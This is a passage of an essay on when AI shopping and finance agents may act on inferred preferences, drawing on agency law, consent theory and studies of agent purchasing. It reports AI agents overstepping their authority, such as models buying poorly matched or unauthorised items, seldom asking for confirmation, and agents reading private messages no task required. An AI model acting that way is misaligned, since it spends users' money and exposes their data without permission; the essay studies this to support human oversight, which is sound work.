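Inferring people's attitudes to risk from their choices between gambles may be no more reliable than asking them. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people six tasks that economists and psychologists use to measure these attitudes. Someone who looked cautious on one task could look bold on another. The researchers suggest that people may partly construct their risk preferences while being measured. All six tasks inferred preferences from behaviour, so this inconsistency is a problem for inference as well as for asking. Bakshi and colleagues report that, in earlier research,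 survey answers were more stable over time than behaviour in such tasks.

What people say about risk is somewhat related to what they own. In the 2007 data, each step up the four-level scale went with 10.4 percentage points more of a household's financial assets in shares, after allowing for age, income and other facts. The link was much weaker in a 2022 survey that used the 0 to 10 scale. For 100 households from that survey, the expected proportion of shares rose only from 26% for the most cautious answer to 37% for the boldest. Bakshi and colleagues note that households are slow to adjust their investments, which would weaken the link. An agent that inferred a user's attitude to risk from her portfolio might therefore mostly be measuring how long ago she last reviewed her investments.

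An agent can get more out of unreliable answers by asking more than one question. By a standard formula, three equally good questions would raise the reliability of the measurement from 0.47 to 0.73. It can also combine an answer with what it would have predicted from other facts about the user. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how far it should move from the prediction towards her answer:

weight on the answer = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

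Here ρ is the reliability of the answer and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. With their figures of 0.47 and 0.21, the weight is 0.33. If a user's age, income and wealth suggest level 2 and she answers level 3, the best estimate is 2.33. This calculation treats every change between the two surveys as noise, so if some of the changes were real, her answer should get more weight. The 2.33 is also only an estimate of her attitude, and doesn't entitle the agent to act as if she had said it.

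### When nobody can ask

Doctors sometimes have to decide on treatment for a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. They often turn to a relative, known as a surrogate, who tries to say what the patient would have wanted. Researchers can test how accurate surrogates are by asking people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and asking their relatives to predict the answers.

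*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of yes-or-no choices right. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. The finding about prior discussion suggests that a general conversation about values may not help much with a specific decision.

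The same three researchers argued in 2007 that a statistical prediction based on what most people in similar circumstances want could be about as accurate as a relative's. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict her individual wishes. They argued that this was feasible but did not test it on patients. The closest measurements are the JARVIS-Bench scores for everyday preferences, but the surrogates usually had fewer options to choose between, so comparing their accuracy with those scores can't show whether relatives or models predict better.

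Patients' answers are also an imperfect standard. A healthy person who says she would refuse a ventilator is predicting her choice in a situation she has never been in. Some of the surrogates' "errors" may therefore be cases where the patient would have decided differently when the time came.

An agent is rarely in the doctor's position, because its user can usually answer within hours. If the user is about to board a long flight, the agent can ask her before she leaves.

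### When each source is more reliable

Behaviour is most informative when someone has made the same choice many times and seen the results. Beshears and colleagues cite a study of credit cards in which new customers paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones. Each time a customer paid a fee, her chance of paying it again the next month fell by a third. An agent would be wrong to treat the early fees as a sign of what she was willing to pay, because she was still learning how to use the card. It should give more weight to her later choices. If a user has bought the same toothpaste for two years, with plenty of chances to switch, her purchases are probably better evidence of what she wants than anything she would say if asked.

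Repetition is much weaker evidence of what she wants if she never made a decision, as with the forgotten subscription. The £5,000 that sat in savings for eight months may be a similar case. Requiring people to choose can help. When one company told new employees to decide about its savings plan within 30 days, about 95% did, and the share who joined was between the rates under the two defaults.

Preferences about new and rare decisions are harder to establish, because people have little experience to inform either their choices or what they say they want. People learn mainly from what happens to them. After Enron and two other companies went bankrupt and wiped out much of their employees' retirement savings, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares. Brief explanations often fail to change behavior too. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page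 survey that taught employees about the matching contributions they were missing but did not lead them to join the plan. An agent investing someone's savings for the first time may therefore learn more by asking about her life, such as whether she is looking for a flat, than by asking about her attitudes.

Choices are usually more informative when the stakes are higher, because a mistake costs money, so an agent should ask about real purchases at real prices instead of imaginary ones. But an expensive choice can still be a poor guide to what someone wants if the product is complicated or the seller markets it well. Funds that track the same American share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and some investors pay the high ones. Investors who picked cheap funds were more confident in their decision than those who picked expensive ones, so asking a user how sure she was about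 a past purchase could help an agent decide how much to rely on it. The agent should also check the fees on the index fund she chose last year before buying more of it.

When someone struggles with self-control, what she says may be a better guide to what she wants than what she does, though her behaviour may better predict what she will do next. In a survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the past year. A shop forecasting cigarette sales should ignore this, but an agent trying to help a smoker should take it into account. People can also say what they want before they face temptation. A diner can say four hours before a meal how many courses she wants, but her choice can be observed only once the dessert tray is in front of her.

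Beshears and colleagues propose that governments, which face the same problem when they design pension schemes, should advise people only when several different measures of their interests agree, and should leave them free to ignore the advice. When the measures conflict, the government should stay out of the decision. The measures conflict for the £5,000, because the user has left the money in savings, perhaps through inertia, but has said once that she is happy to take risks. The agent could point out the difference and ask her which is closer to what she wants now.

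## Why predicting a choice is not the same as being authorised to make it

Better data and better models may eventually remove many of these errors. But even an agent that always knew what the user would choose could lack the right to choose for her. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A prediction is a claim about what the user would choose.
2. Authority to spend her money comes either from something she has done, such as giving an instruction, or from a rule that takes the place of her consent, such as a rule for emergencies.
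3. A prediction is neither of these, however accurate it is.

If the premises are true, accuracy alone does not give an agent authority. The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the case for it before partly disagreeing. On this view, consent is a power that people have over what is theirs, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Hypothetical consent, which a person would have given but didn't, therefore authorises nothing.

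### A perfect predictor

An agent might spend a user's money for a year without any instruction from her, yet buy exactly what she would have bought, from the same shops on the same days. She would end the year with the same goods and bank balance as if she had done the shopping herself, and she would have saved many hours. Someone who cares only about results should say that the agent has done nothing wrong.

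But if she asks the agent why it bought the coffee, "you told me to" would justify the purchase in a way that "you would have bought it anyway" would not. Predicting that she would give permission doesn't justify it either. Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Even if you were certain he would say yes, you could still wrong him by taking the book.

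*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that estimates how likely a user is to grant a new request for her data, based on her past decisions about sharing data and those of other users. The model then outputs "allow" or "deny" depending on whether the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the model wrongly allows and wrongly denies requests at equal rates, although a wrong "allow" gives away her data and a wrong "deny" only withholds it. A model like this could save her time by filling in a settings page for her to check, but if she never checks it, the model's estimate has replaced her decision.

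Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter, because people value autonomy for two reasons. They want their lives to fit their deepest commitments, and they want the final say over certain things, which Enoch calls sovereignty. In one of Enoch's examples, a daughter worried about her parent's health refuses to pass the salt. Salt has nothing to do with the parent's deepest commitments, but the decision is still the parent's. Hypothetical consent can help others respect a person's commitments, but not her sovereignty, which depends on what she actually decides.

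An accurate prediction can make an unauthorised purchase less bad, but the purchase is still unauthorised. An agent that buys canvas shoes for a vegan without her permission has made a decision that was hers to make. If it buys leather shoes, it has also gone against something she cares about deeply.

Losing the final say over toothpaste is a small loss that many people would overlook. But real agents, unlike the perfect predictor, will often guess wrong without knowing it. Both the user and the agent can check an instruction. If accuracy gave authority instead, an overconfident agent would believe it had permission when it didn't, and the user might find out only from her bank statement.

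### The case for letting the agent choose

Asking for permission can go against what people want. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, notes that many people would rather leave decisions about their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and may even pay for this. Deciding not to choose is also a choice, and Sunstein argues that forcing people to make decisions they want to hand over can be paternalistic. Someone who sets up an agent so that she can stop thinking about groceries has made such a choice, and an agent that asks her about every item ignores it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that a user who delegates is exercising her autonomy, so a website needs a good reason to block her agent.

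Frequent requests also make consent less meaningful. If an agent asks for approval thirty times a week, the user will probably start tapping "yes" without reading. Those thirty taps may reflect her wishes less well than one instruction she thought about for five minutes.

People who know each other well often don't ask. A man who orders his wife's usual coffee while she parks the car relies on implied consent, meaning consent given through conduct instead of words. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for a nurse holding a vaccine also gives implied consent. An agent that has read five years of a user's messages may predict her tastes better than her husband can, so it seems odd to hold the agent to a stricter standard.

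These arguments show that consent can be broad, unspoken and given long in advance, but not that an agent can do without it. The patient rolls up her sleeve in front of the nurse, and both understand what it means. The wife has accepted the same coffee dozens of times and could have objected each time. By contrast, a user who bought toothpaste before she had an agent was buying from a shop, and she wasn't telling anyone to buy more. If the agent has since reordered it three times and told her each time, and she has left the reorders switched on, her conduct is much more like the wife's. The husband also earns nothing from the coffee, and he will hear immediately if he gets it wrong.

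Sunstein's argument is harder to answer where it also extends to people who *would* choose not to choose if someone asked them. Their consent is hypothetical too, but it is consent to delegation instead of to a purchase. If agents need actual consent to delegation, every user has to make at least one decision, even if she would prefer to make none. Someone also has to pick a default for what the agent does until she decides.

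For Sunstein, whether to ask people to choose depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm an error would do. By that test, an agent should usually ask about the scope of its authority when the user sets it up, because one answer or one wrong assumption can affect hundreds of purchases. Until the user answers, the agent can recommend products without buying them, which leaves her little to undo.

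### How agency law deals with incomplete instructions

Lawyers have long had to decide what a representative may do when the instructions don't cover a situation. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (American Law Institute, 2006), an influential summary of American law, says that an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it believes that the principal wants it to do so, and that belief is reasonable given what the principal has communicated to it in words or conduct.

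Inference is therefore central to agency law, but the agent interprets what the principal has communicated. A user who leaves £5,000 untouched for eight months hasn't communicated anything to her agent. If she then types "put my spare £5,000 to work", she has given it an instruction, and the agent can use the index fund she bought last year to help work out what she means.

Actual authority includes implied authority, which covers steps that the principal never mentioned but that the task requires. Open Casebook gives the example of asking someone to repair a car's brakes. The request covers each turn of the socket wrench but clearly not setting up a research laboratory for new braking technology. Whether it covers ordering parts is less obvious. Disputes are often about such details. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes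 a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners.

An agent that goes beyond its authority can be liable for the result. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent that overspends by $50 without authority has to pay the difference.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains that agents must make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and that in some circumstances they have a duty to seek clarification. Kolt adds that asking burdens the principal and can defeat the purpose of delegating. An agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows the principal would want, such as the three-month wait for cash in the earlier fund example.

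An agent can lose its authority to act because it predicts that the user would object, but it can't gain authority by predicting that she would agree. Under the Restatement, an agent loses its actual authority if circumstances change so much that it should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a user has told her agent to invest £200 a month, and it then reads an email saying that she has lost her job. It should stop and ask, even though she hasn't cancelled the instruction. Treating the two predictions differently makes sense because wrongly delaying an investment usually does less harm than wrongly making one, and she can restart the payments with one word.

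A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If an agent orders £60 boots without authority and the user keeps wearing them, knowing what they cost and how the agent came to buy them, she has probably ratified the purchase. The law then treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. But ratification is something she does, so it fits the second premise. An agent that buys the boots because it expects her to keep them is acting without her permission, and she may not give it later.

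A shop can sometimes hold a user to a purchase she never authorised if her agent had apparent authority. This means that the shop reasonably believed the agent could act for her, and that she did something to create that belief. In the earlier example of the shirt the user told her agent not to buy, she might have created it by approving the login token. Apparent authority protects the shop, but the agent still isn't excused for buying the shirt against her instructions.

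These rules are also hard to apply to software. Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents but doesn't claim that it governs them directly. The Restatement describes computer programs as tools of the people who use them, but qualifies this with "at present". An AI agent can't pay back the $50, so a court or a contract has to determine whether the user, the developer or the shop bears the loss. The threat of having to pay might make a human agent more careful, but it won't necessarily have that effect on an AI agent. Kolt argues that effective governance of AI agents requires dividing liability among those who design, operate and use them. Kolt also suggests training agents to be uncertain about their user's goals, which makes them more likely to ask when instructions are ambiguous.

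### Deciding for someone who cannot answer

Medicine has a well-developed practice of acting on predicted choices. When a patient can't decide about treatment, her surrogate is often expected to use substituted judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines this as reconstructing what the patient would have wanted if she had been able to decide. Under the usual order of priority, the surrogate first follows any instructions the patient left, then tries to reconstruct her choice, and considers her general interests only if there is too little evidence of what she wanted.

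Supporters of using AI to predict patients' wishes have suggested that an accurate prediction may be enough to respect a patient's autonomy. In their 2024 proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues wrote that one way to do this is simply to "get the right answer". But according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), Earp and colleagues have since agreed that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences.

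Funer and Hempeler rank even a highly accurate prediction below the patient's own instructions, for two reasons. Instructions are better evidence, because they record a preference that the patient actually formed. They are also decisions, because in writing them the patient exercises control over her treatment as well as revealing what she would like. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A user exercises the same kind of control, on a smaller scale, when she gives a shopping agent a standing instruction, but not when she simply builds up a purchase history.

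The defence of substituted judgement depends on the patient being unable to answer. Someone has to decide for her, so a surrogate who predicts her choice isn't taking the decision away from her. Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious, though her deep commitments still matter. But if she is awake and capable, doctors must accept her decision, even if her family is sure she would have chosen differently. Surrogates also often predict wrongly, which is another reason to ask her whenever possible.

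A user can nearly always answer her agent eventually, but perhaps not in time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, a narrow legal rule that lets someone act for another person without her consent. Kolt describes a similar rule for human agents, who may appoint a helper in an emergency if they can't reach the principal and need to protect her interests. If a pipe bursts while a user is on a long flight, her agent could reasonably call a plumber. A sale on trainers that ends before she lands is a weaker case, because missing a discount is not an emergency. If the shop will hold a pair until the evening, the agent can reserve them and let her decide.

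### Privacy and conflicts of interest

Acting on a correct inference can also be wrong because of what it reveals. Suppose an agent infers from a user's pharmacy receipts and cancelled wine order that she is probably pregnant, and adds folic acid to the shopping basket she shares with two flatmates. The guess is right, she would have bought the tablets herself, and they cost £4. But she had told nobody, and now her flatmates know. She would have kept the secret if the agent had asked her privately, or if it hadn't tried to work out why her shopping had changed.

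Asking often requires less personal data as well. An agent might read a user's emails, calendar and bank statements to estimate whether she will need her £5,000. If it asks instead, it needs only her answer, and she can leave out the reason. The DRCF notes that data protection rules require organisations to use only the data necessary for a specific purpose. It will be hard to show that an agent needed the whole inbox when it could have asked one question. Questions can be intrusive too, but she can refuse to answer them.

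A user's consent to the use of her data may not authorise the choices an agent makes with it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that agreeing to share data can limit a person's later choices in ways she couldn't have foreseen. For example, a user might let an agent read her bank statements to find cheaper groceries. If the agent concludes that she is short of money and stops showing her holiday offers, she may never learn what she has missed.

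A company that profits from a purchase also has a reason to interpret doubt in its own favour. Suppose it emails customers that it will renew their £80 plans on Friday unless they object. It earns £80 from everyone who misses the email, so it has little reason to make the email noticeable. If it had to treat silence as a refusal, it would lose that £80 and work much harder to get an answer.

Human agents may not exploit gaps in their instructions in this way. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal and must not accept a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions. The principal can consent to an exception, but only if the agent deals fairly with her and tells her every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement. Her consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect. A line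 in the terms of service about "commercial partners" would probably not meet these conditions. The DRCF warns that undisclosed partnerships may influence what AI agents do. Kolt suggests that regulators could presume an AI agent disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user.

Nearly every company that offers an agent makes money from it, so banning all conflicts of interest would rule out most agents. A narrower rule would let a company carry out clear instructions that earn it a disclosed commission, but not interpret ambiguous instructions to its own financial advantage.

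### Conditions for acting on an inference

These arguments suggest six conditions under which an agent might legitimately act on an inference. Each has counterexamples in both directions:

| Condition | A purchase that meets it but is wrong | A purchase that fails it but is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The user has authorised this kind of purchase | The agent restocks a month's food the day before she moves abroad | It calls a plumber for a burst pipe while she is on a plane |
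| The stakes are low | It adds £4 folic acid tablets to a shared basket | It books the £900 flight that she chose |
| She can reverse it | It orders ten coats with free returns, and she has to post nine back | It buys the non-refundable train ticket that she asked for |
| The agent gives notice | It sends an email that she won't see until after the deadline | It reorders toothpaste after she has told it not to bother her about toothpaste |
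| She can easily correct it | She can sell an unwanted fund with one tap, but only after its price has fallen | It places the final bid that she authorised at an auction |
| The company has no conflict of interest | It gives £50 of her money to a charity that she would have supported | It earns a disclosed commission on the boiler that she picked |

Most of the purchases in the right-hand column are acceptable because the user asked for them. The exception is the plumber, where a rule for emergencies takes the place of her request. The other five conditions can't replace her authorisation, even when an agent meets them all. Suppose an agent she never asked to shop buys her four £3 items a week that it thinks she will like. It tells her about each one, lets her cancel or return it, and earns nothing. She still has to keep checking parcels or lose over £600 a year.

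A user's authorisation may also be narrower than it looks. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a user's right to delegate to an agent as limited in scope and revocable. In a survey described in *PrivacySIM* (2026), 203 people in the US set permissions for an imagined future assistant. The same person might share her location with one app for one purpose and refuse it to another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for an apparently identical task. It also warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents working on it may continue.

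Stakes, reversibility, notice, correction and conflicts of interest mainly affect how broadly an agent should interpret a vague instruction. "Keep me stocked" can reasonably cover buying a different brand of toothpaste when the usual one has sold out. "Put my spare £5,000 to work" could cover buying shares, but a mistake would be expensive and might go unnoticed for months, so the agent should treat it as a request for a recommendation until the user says otherwise.

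An agent also has to infer how broadly to interpret an instruction, and it can get that wrong too. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. A user who says "household goods, up to £20 an order, and ask me about anything new" leaves the agent much less to guess.

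## Where people draw the line for automatic purchases

An agent can easily follow a limit such as "household goods, up to £20 an order", but most people have never had to write one. To find the limits people would set, Shimizu and colleagues described purchases to them one at a time and asked how far an agent could go without checking. They then asked sixteen language models about the same kinds of purchase and compared the answers.

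### Five steps from recommending to buying

An agent in the study can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout or complete the purchase. It can also look for more information, ask the user a question or stop. Shimizu and colleagues count adding to the cart and every later step as committing to buy, because the agent is then acting inside the transaction instead of advising. The models went past the cart to the checkout or purchase stage in 97% of their commitments.

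The researchers based the clothing cases on real Amazon shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as fit, in reviews of at least two purchases. For hotels, they took concerns such as noise from Booking.com reviews. They wrote a purchase for each concern in which everything was favourable, and then usually changed one factor at a time, so that any change in the answer had to come from that factor. The clothing cases varied like this:

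| Factor | Favourable version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the product | It settles the shopper's concern | Reviews disagree, or there is no information |
| Reversibility | Returnable within 30 days for about $8 | Final sale |
| Price | 60% of her limit for such items | 12%, 35% or 90% of her limit |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
| Fit with her taste | Good | Poor |

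A few cases combined changes. In one, a new seller with no ratings offered the product at 12% of the shopper's limit and gave no reason for the low price.

Fifteen annotators judged 270 cases. They treated the shopper's profile as their own and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, buy after confirmation, or buy automatically. One annotator judged every case and the others judged 60 each, so each case had four or five labels.

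### What the annotators allowed

Even when everything was favourable, the annotators did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels. In 33 of those they wanted the agent to get their approval first, and in the other four they ruled out the purchase.

The annotators often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.25. They agreed most about final sales, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first and two annotators gave the same answer 71% of the time. For products that suited the shopper's taste poorly, the figure was 34%, about what chance would produce. They disagreed even about the suspicious bargain, refusing it in 24 labels, wanting confirmation in 23 and letting the agent buy it in 15.

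A single rule for everyone would therefore be wrong for many people. An agent that always asked before a final sale would please nearly all these annotators, but no rule about price would please as many.

### How far the models went

Shimizu and colleagues encouraged the models to buy. They told the models that the user had delegated the purchase, did not want interruptions unless they were truly necessary, and would regard a recommendation alone as an unfinished task. The researchers chose this wording because models asked only for advice stopped at a recommendation, which hid the behaviour the study was meant to examine.

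In the poor-fit cases, where the prompt said the product was a weak match for the user's taste, the models still committed to buying 89% of the time. The annotators allowed an automatic purchase in 29% of their labels there. Some models were much less likely to buy when evidence about the product was missing than when the fit was poor. Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models bought between 57% and 77% of the poor-fit items, but none of the items with no information about the shopper's concern.

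The researchers also tried five standing instructions, from very cautious to very relaxed. When the user said to ask if there was any doubt, every model held back almost every time evidence was missing or contradictory. When she said not to bother checking, the models held back only about 60% of the time overall, and some of the smaller ones hardly ever did. The models also held back from buying 92% of final-sale clothing under the cautious instruction, compared with 17% under the relaxed one.

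An explicit price limit worked much better. Under the more relaxed instructions, price had little effect on whether the models bought, as long as it was below the user's limit. At 20% above the limit, they almost never bought. Setting a price limit can therefore give a user who worries about overspending a lot of protection, at least with these models.

Shimizu and colleagues compared all five instructions with the same human labels. A model that buys because the user told it not to check may therefore count as overreaching by the annotators' standard, even though it followed its user's instructions. The results under the relaxed instructions are better evidence of how much caution a model keeps when nobody asks for it.

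With the original delegation prompt, the models also asked for confirmation in only about 4% of cases, while the annotators wanted it in half. In cases where an annotator had not authorised an automatic purchase, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought least often, at 39%, while Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B bought in 87%.

### Checking the evidence separately

The study's simplest remedy is a second, cheaper model that checks each purchase before it goes through. This model is given only the shopper's concern and the product information. If that information doesn't settle the concern, the agent has to ask the user.

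When the researchers applied this check to the agents' recorded decisions, it stopped every purchase with missing or contradictory evidence. Under the most relaxed instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. Only 2% of purchases with good evidence triggered an unnecessary request. Relying instead on each agent's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the bad purchases.

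This test was easy, however, because the researchers had removed or contradicted the evidence themselves, which made the gaps clearer than on a real shop's page. Nobody has tried the checker in a real shop. The checker also considers only evidence, so if the reviews agree that a coat fits well, it will let the agent buy the coat in a final sale, although most of the annotators would have wanted to confirm first.

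### Learning one person's line

A more personal remedy is to learn where each user draws the line. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's labels. It estimated how much each factor, such as a final sale or a high price, changed the chance that the annotator would allow an automatic purchase. With 30 to 40 labels, it predicted whether they would allow other purchases with a median accuracy of 79%, ranging from 61% to 93% across annotators.

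Always guessing each annotator's most common answer was right 68% of the time on average, which makes those figures less impressive. But for most annotators that answer was "don't buy automatically", so this method would find almost none of the purchases they were happy to delegate. The best version of the learned models found more than three-quarters of those purchases. The learned models also did better than the best single combination of model and standing instruction out of the 80 the researchers tried.

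The learned models still made too many mistakes to run unsupervised. Even in the best version, the annotator had not authorised about 35% of the purchases the model would have made automatically. That error rate might be tolerable for toothpaste if the user had agreed to the arrangement, but not for a £900 sofa that can't be returned. Even an accurate prediction doesn't give an agent authority to buy, so the learned line for automatic purchases is more useful as a draft for the user to approve.

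Learning where someone draws the line for clothes also didn't help the model predict where they draw it for hotels. The researchers tested this on the one annotator who had judged all 270 cases. When they trained and tested the model on the same kind of purchase, it chose correctly among the three options 83 to 91% of the time. When they trained it on clothes and tested it on hotels, or the reverse, it was right 31 to 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

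The same factors mattered for clothes and hotels, but this annotator weighted them differently. The annotators as a group also allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50% of labels) than for clothes (25%). An agent that applied a user's clothes rule to hotels would therefore tend to ask her too often, and one that applied her hotel rule to clothes would tend to buy without asking too often. We can't tell how common this is from one person, particularly one who belonged to the research team. But until somebody tests more people, an agent shouldn't assume that what it learned from a user's clothes shopping applies to her travel bookings.

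### Writing the line on a card

The learned line can also become a set of written instructions. For each annotator, a template turned the statistical model into a short policy card, with rules such as "confirm first when nonreturnable". The researchers added the card to the shopping agent's prompt and counted its unauthorised purchases again. All sixteen models improved:

| Model | Unauthorised cases bought, no card | Unauthorised cases bought, with card |
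|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

With the card, the models asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, compared with 4% without it. But they also missed 36% of the purchases that the annotators would have let them make, up from 15%. The researchers wrote each card from the same cases they used to test it, so the test measures how well a model follows a card, not whether the card would suit new purchases.

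### How far to trust the study

The annotators were playing a role, with no money at stake, and most came from the authors' professional and academic network. Two were authors of the paper and together supplied 30% of the labels. Without those two, the other annotators still withheld automatic purchase in 56% of labels when everything was favourable, and agreement fell only slightly, to 0.23.

Shimizu and colleagues argue that much of the low agreement reflects real differences between people, because they could predict a person's answers from her other answers, which would not work if she answered at random. But they never showed anyone the same case twice, so they can't tell how much a person's own answers would change from week to week.

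The cases are also synthetic. They put the relevant facts in labelled fields, while a real shop might put its returns policy several pages away. When the researchers tested five models on longer, more realistic product pages, missing evidence still held the models back nearly as much.

The authors work for the research arm of a fashion retailer, which could profit from agents that buy more. Their main finding goes against that interest because it gives shops a reason to let agents do less. But they also present a way to identify purchases an agent can make without asking, and independent researchers should test it on real shoppers.

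### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Letting users write their own rules takes less effort than having them label 30 or 40 purchases. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that user-written rules gave people less protection than approving each action separately.

Yan asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the eighteen actions the agent attempted, eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four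 categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. They chose "never" sixteen times and "allow" ten times. Most of their rules therefore settled nothing in advance. The agent came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes:

| Who decided | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when the agent asked |
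|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 40% |
| A model, with the user deciding doubtful cases | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 67% |

The rule-writers differed significantly from the people who approved everything, but their difference from the group with a model reviewer was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The approval rates in the last column are not quite comparable, because the agent asked rule-writers only about actions they had marked "ask", which left out people who had chosen "never". Leaving them out can't explain the whole difference, though. The agent asked 31 rule-writers about the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. If the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, still well above the 32% and 39% in the other groups. Yan's data can't show why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they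 had dealt with the risk, much as people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked an assistant's reply less after answering its questions.

It's also debatable whether these approvals were failures. Yan calls all seven extra actions overreach because nobody had requested them, but someone who sees "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and taps "allow" has authorised the purchase. She may have wanted a quiet seat, and because the money was imaginary, she lost nothing by approving it. More worryingly, rule-writers let the agent read their private messages in 17 of the 23 cases where it asked, although nothing in the tasks required it.

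The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to about 11. But writing them took time, and the total time saved over one simulated day was too small to be reliable. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how much an agent does without her noticing.

Four categories may have been too few. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. Shimizu and colleagues' cards avoid some of this problem by building narrower rules from decisions about particular purchases. This approach also suits people better if they find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule, as participants in the GATE study seemed to.

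### Predicting the answer instead

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tried to avoid both the rules and most of the questions by predicting whether a user would share a piece of data. In the study, 205 people trained an imaginary assistant by answering requests such as whether a travel tool could have their passport details. They could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only.

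Their best model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 69% for approving every request. Without any of a person's past decisions, the model scored 66.9%, and adding that person's answers to requests from one to four tasks raised this by about eleven points. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the model's most confident predictions, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

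Accuracy was much lower for payment details, the data that matters most to a shopping agent. It was only 59.1%, mostly because the model refused requests that people would have allowed. Wrongly refusing access is safer than wrongly allowing it, but it prevents the agent from making purchases.

The test also left out the hardest cases, in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These made up more than half of the total, but the researchers scored the model only on "always" and "never" answers. An agent with a payment card would also need to recognise when to ask again.

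People in all three experiments often wanted the agent to ask, but each experiment offered asking as a ready-made middle option, and people may pick such an option because it looks safe. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 American adults instead described in their own words how an AI system should help with everyday tasks. Only 9% of their answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the system did. But most of the tasks were not purchases, and in two-thirds of the answers people asked for help with the task, perhaps taking for granted that they would still decide.

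### What people say about letting agents pay

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports the most direct survey of the question, which asked online adults in the US, UK and Canada in April 2026 about agents that pay on their behalf. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. Many were happy for it to compare products, and some would let it fill the cart. The few who would accept automatic payment mostly had routine or cheap purchases in mind.

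People are a little more comfortable with an agent using their card if they requested the purchase. Even then, half of the 2,026 American adults surveyed were uncomfortable (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). SEON, which published the survey, sells fraud prevention, so it has some commercial interest in people worrying about this.

Shimizu and colleagues take their figures, 74% for delegating routine shopping and one in ten for automatic purchases, from an Accenture survey. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, also reports one in ten but describes the 74% as people who trust a personal agent more than their best friend. Because the two sources disagree on what the 74% measures, the one-in-ten figure is safer to rely on.

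### Whether these attitudes will last

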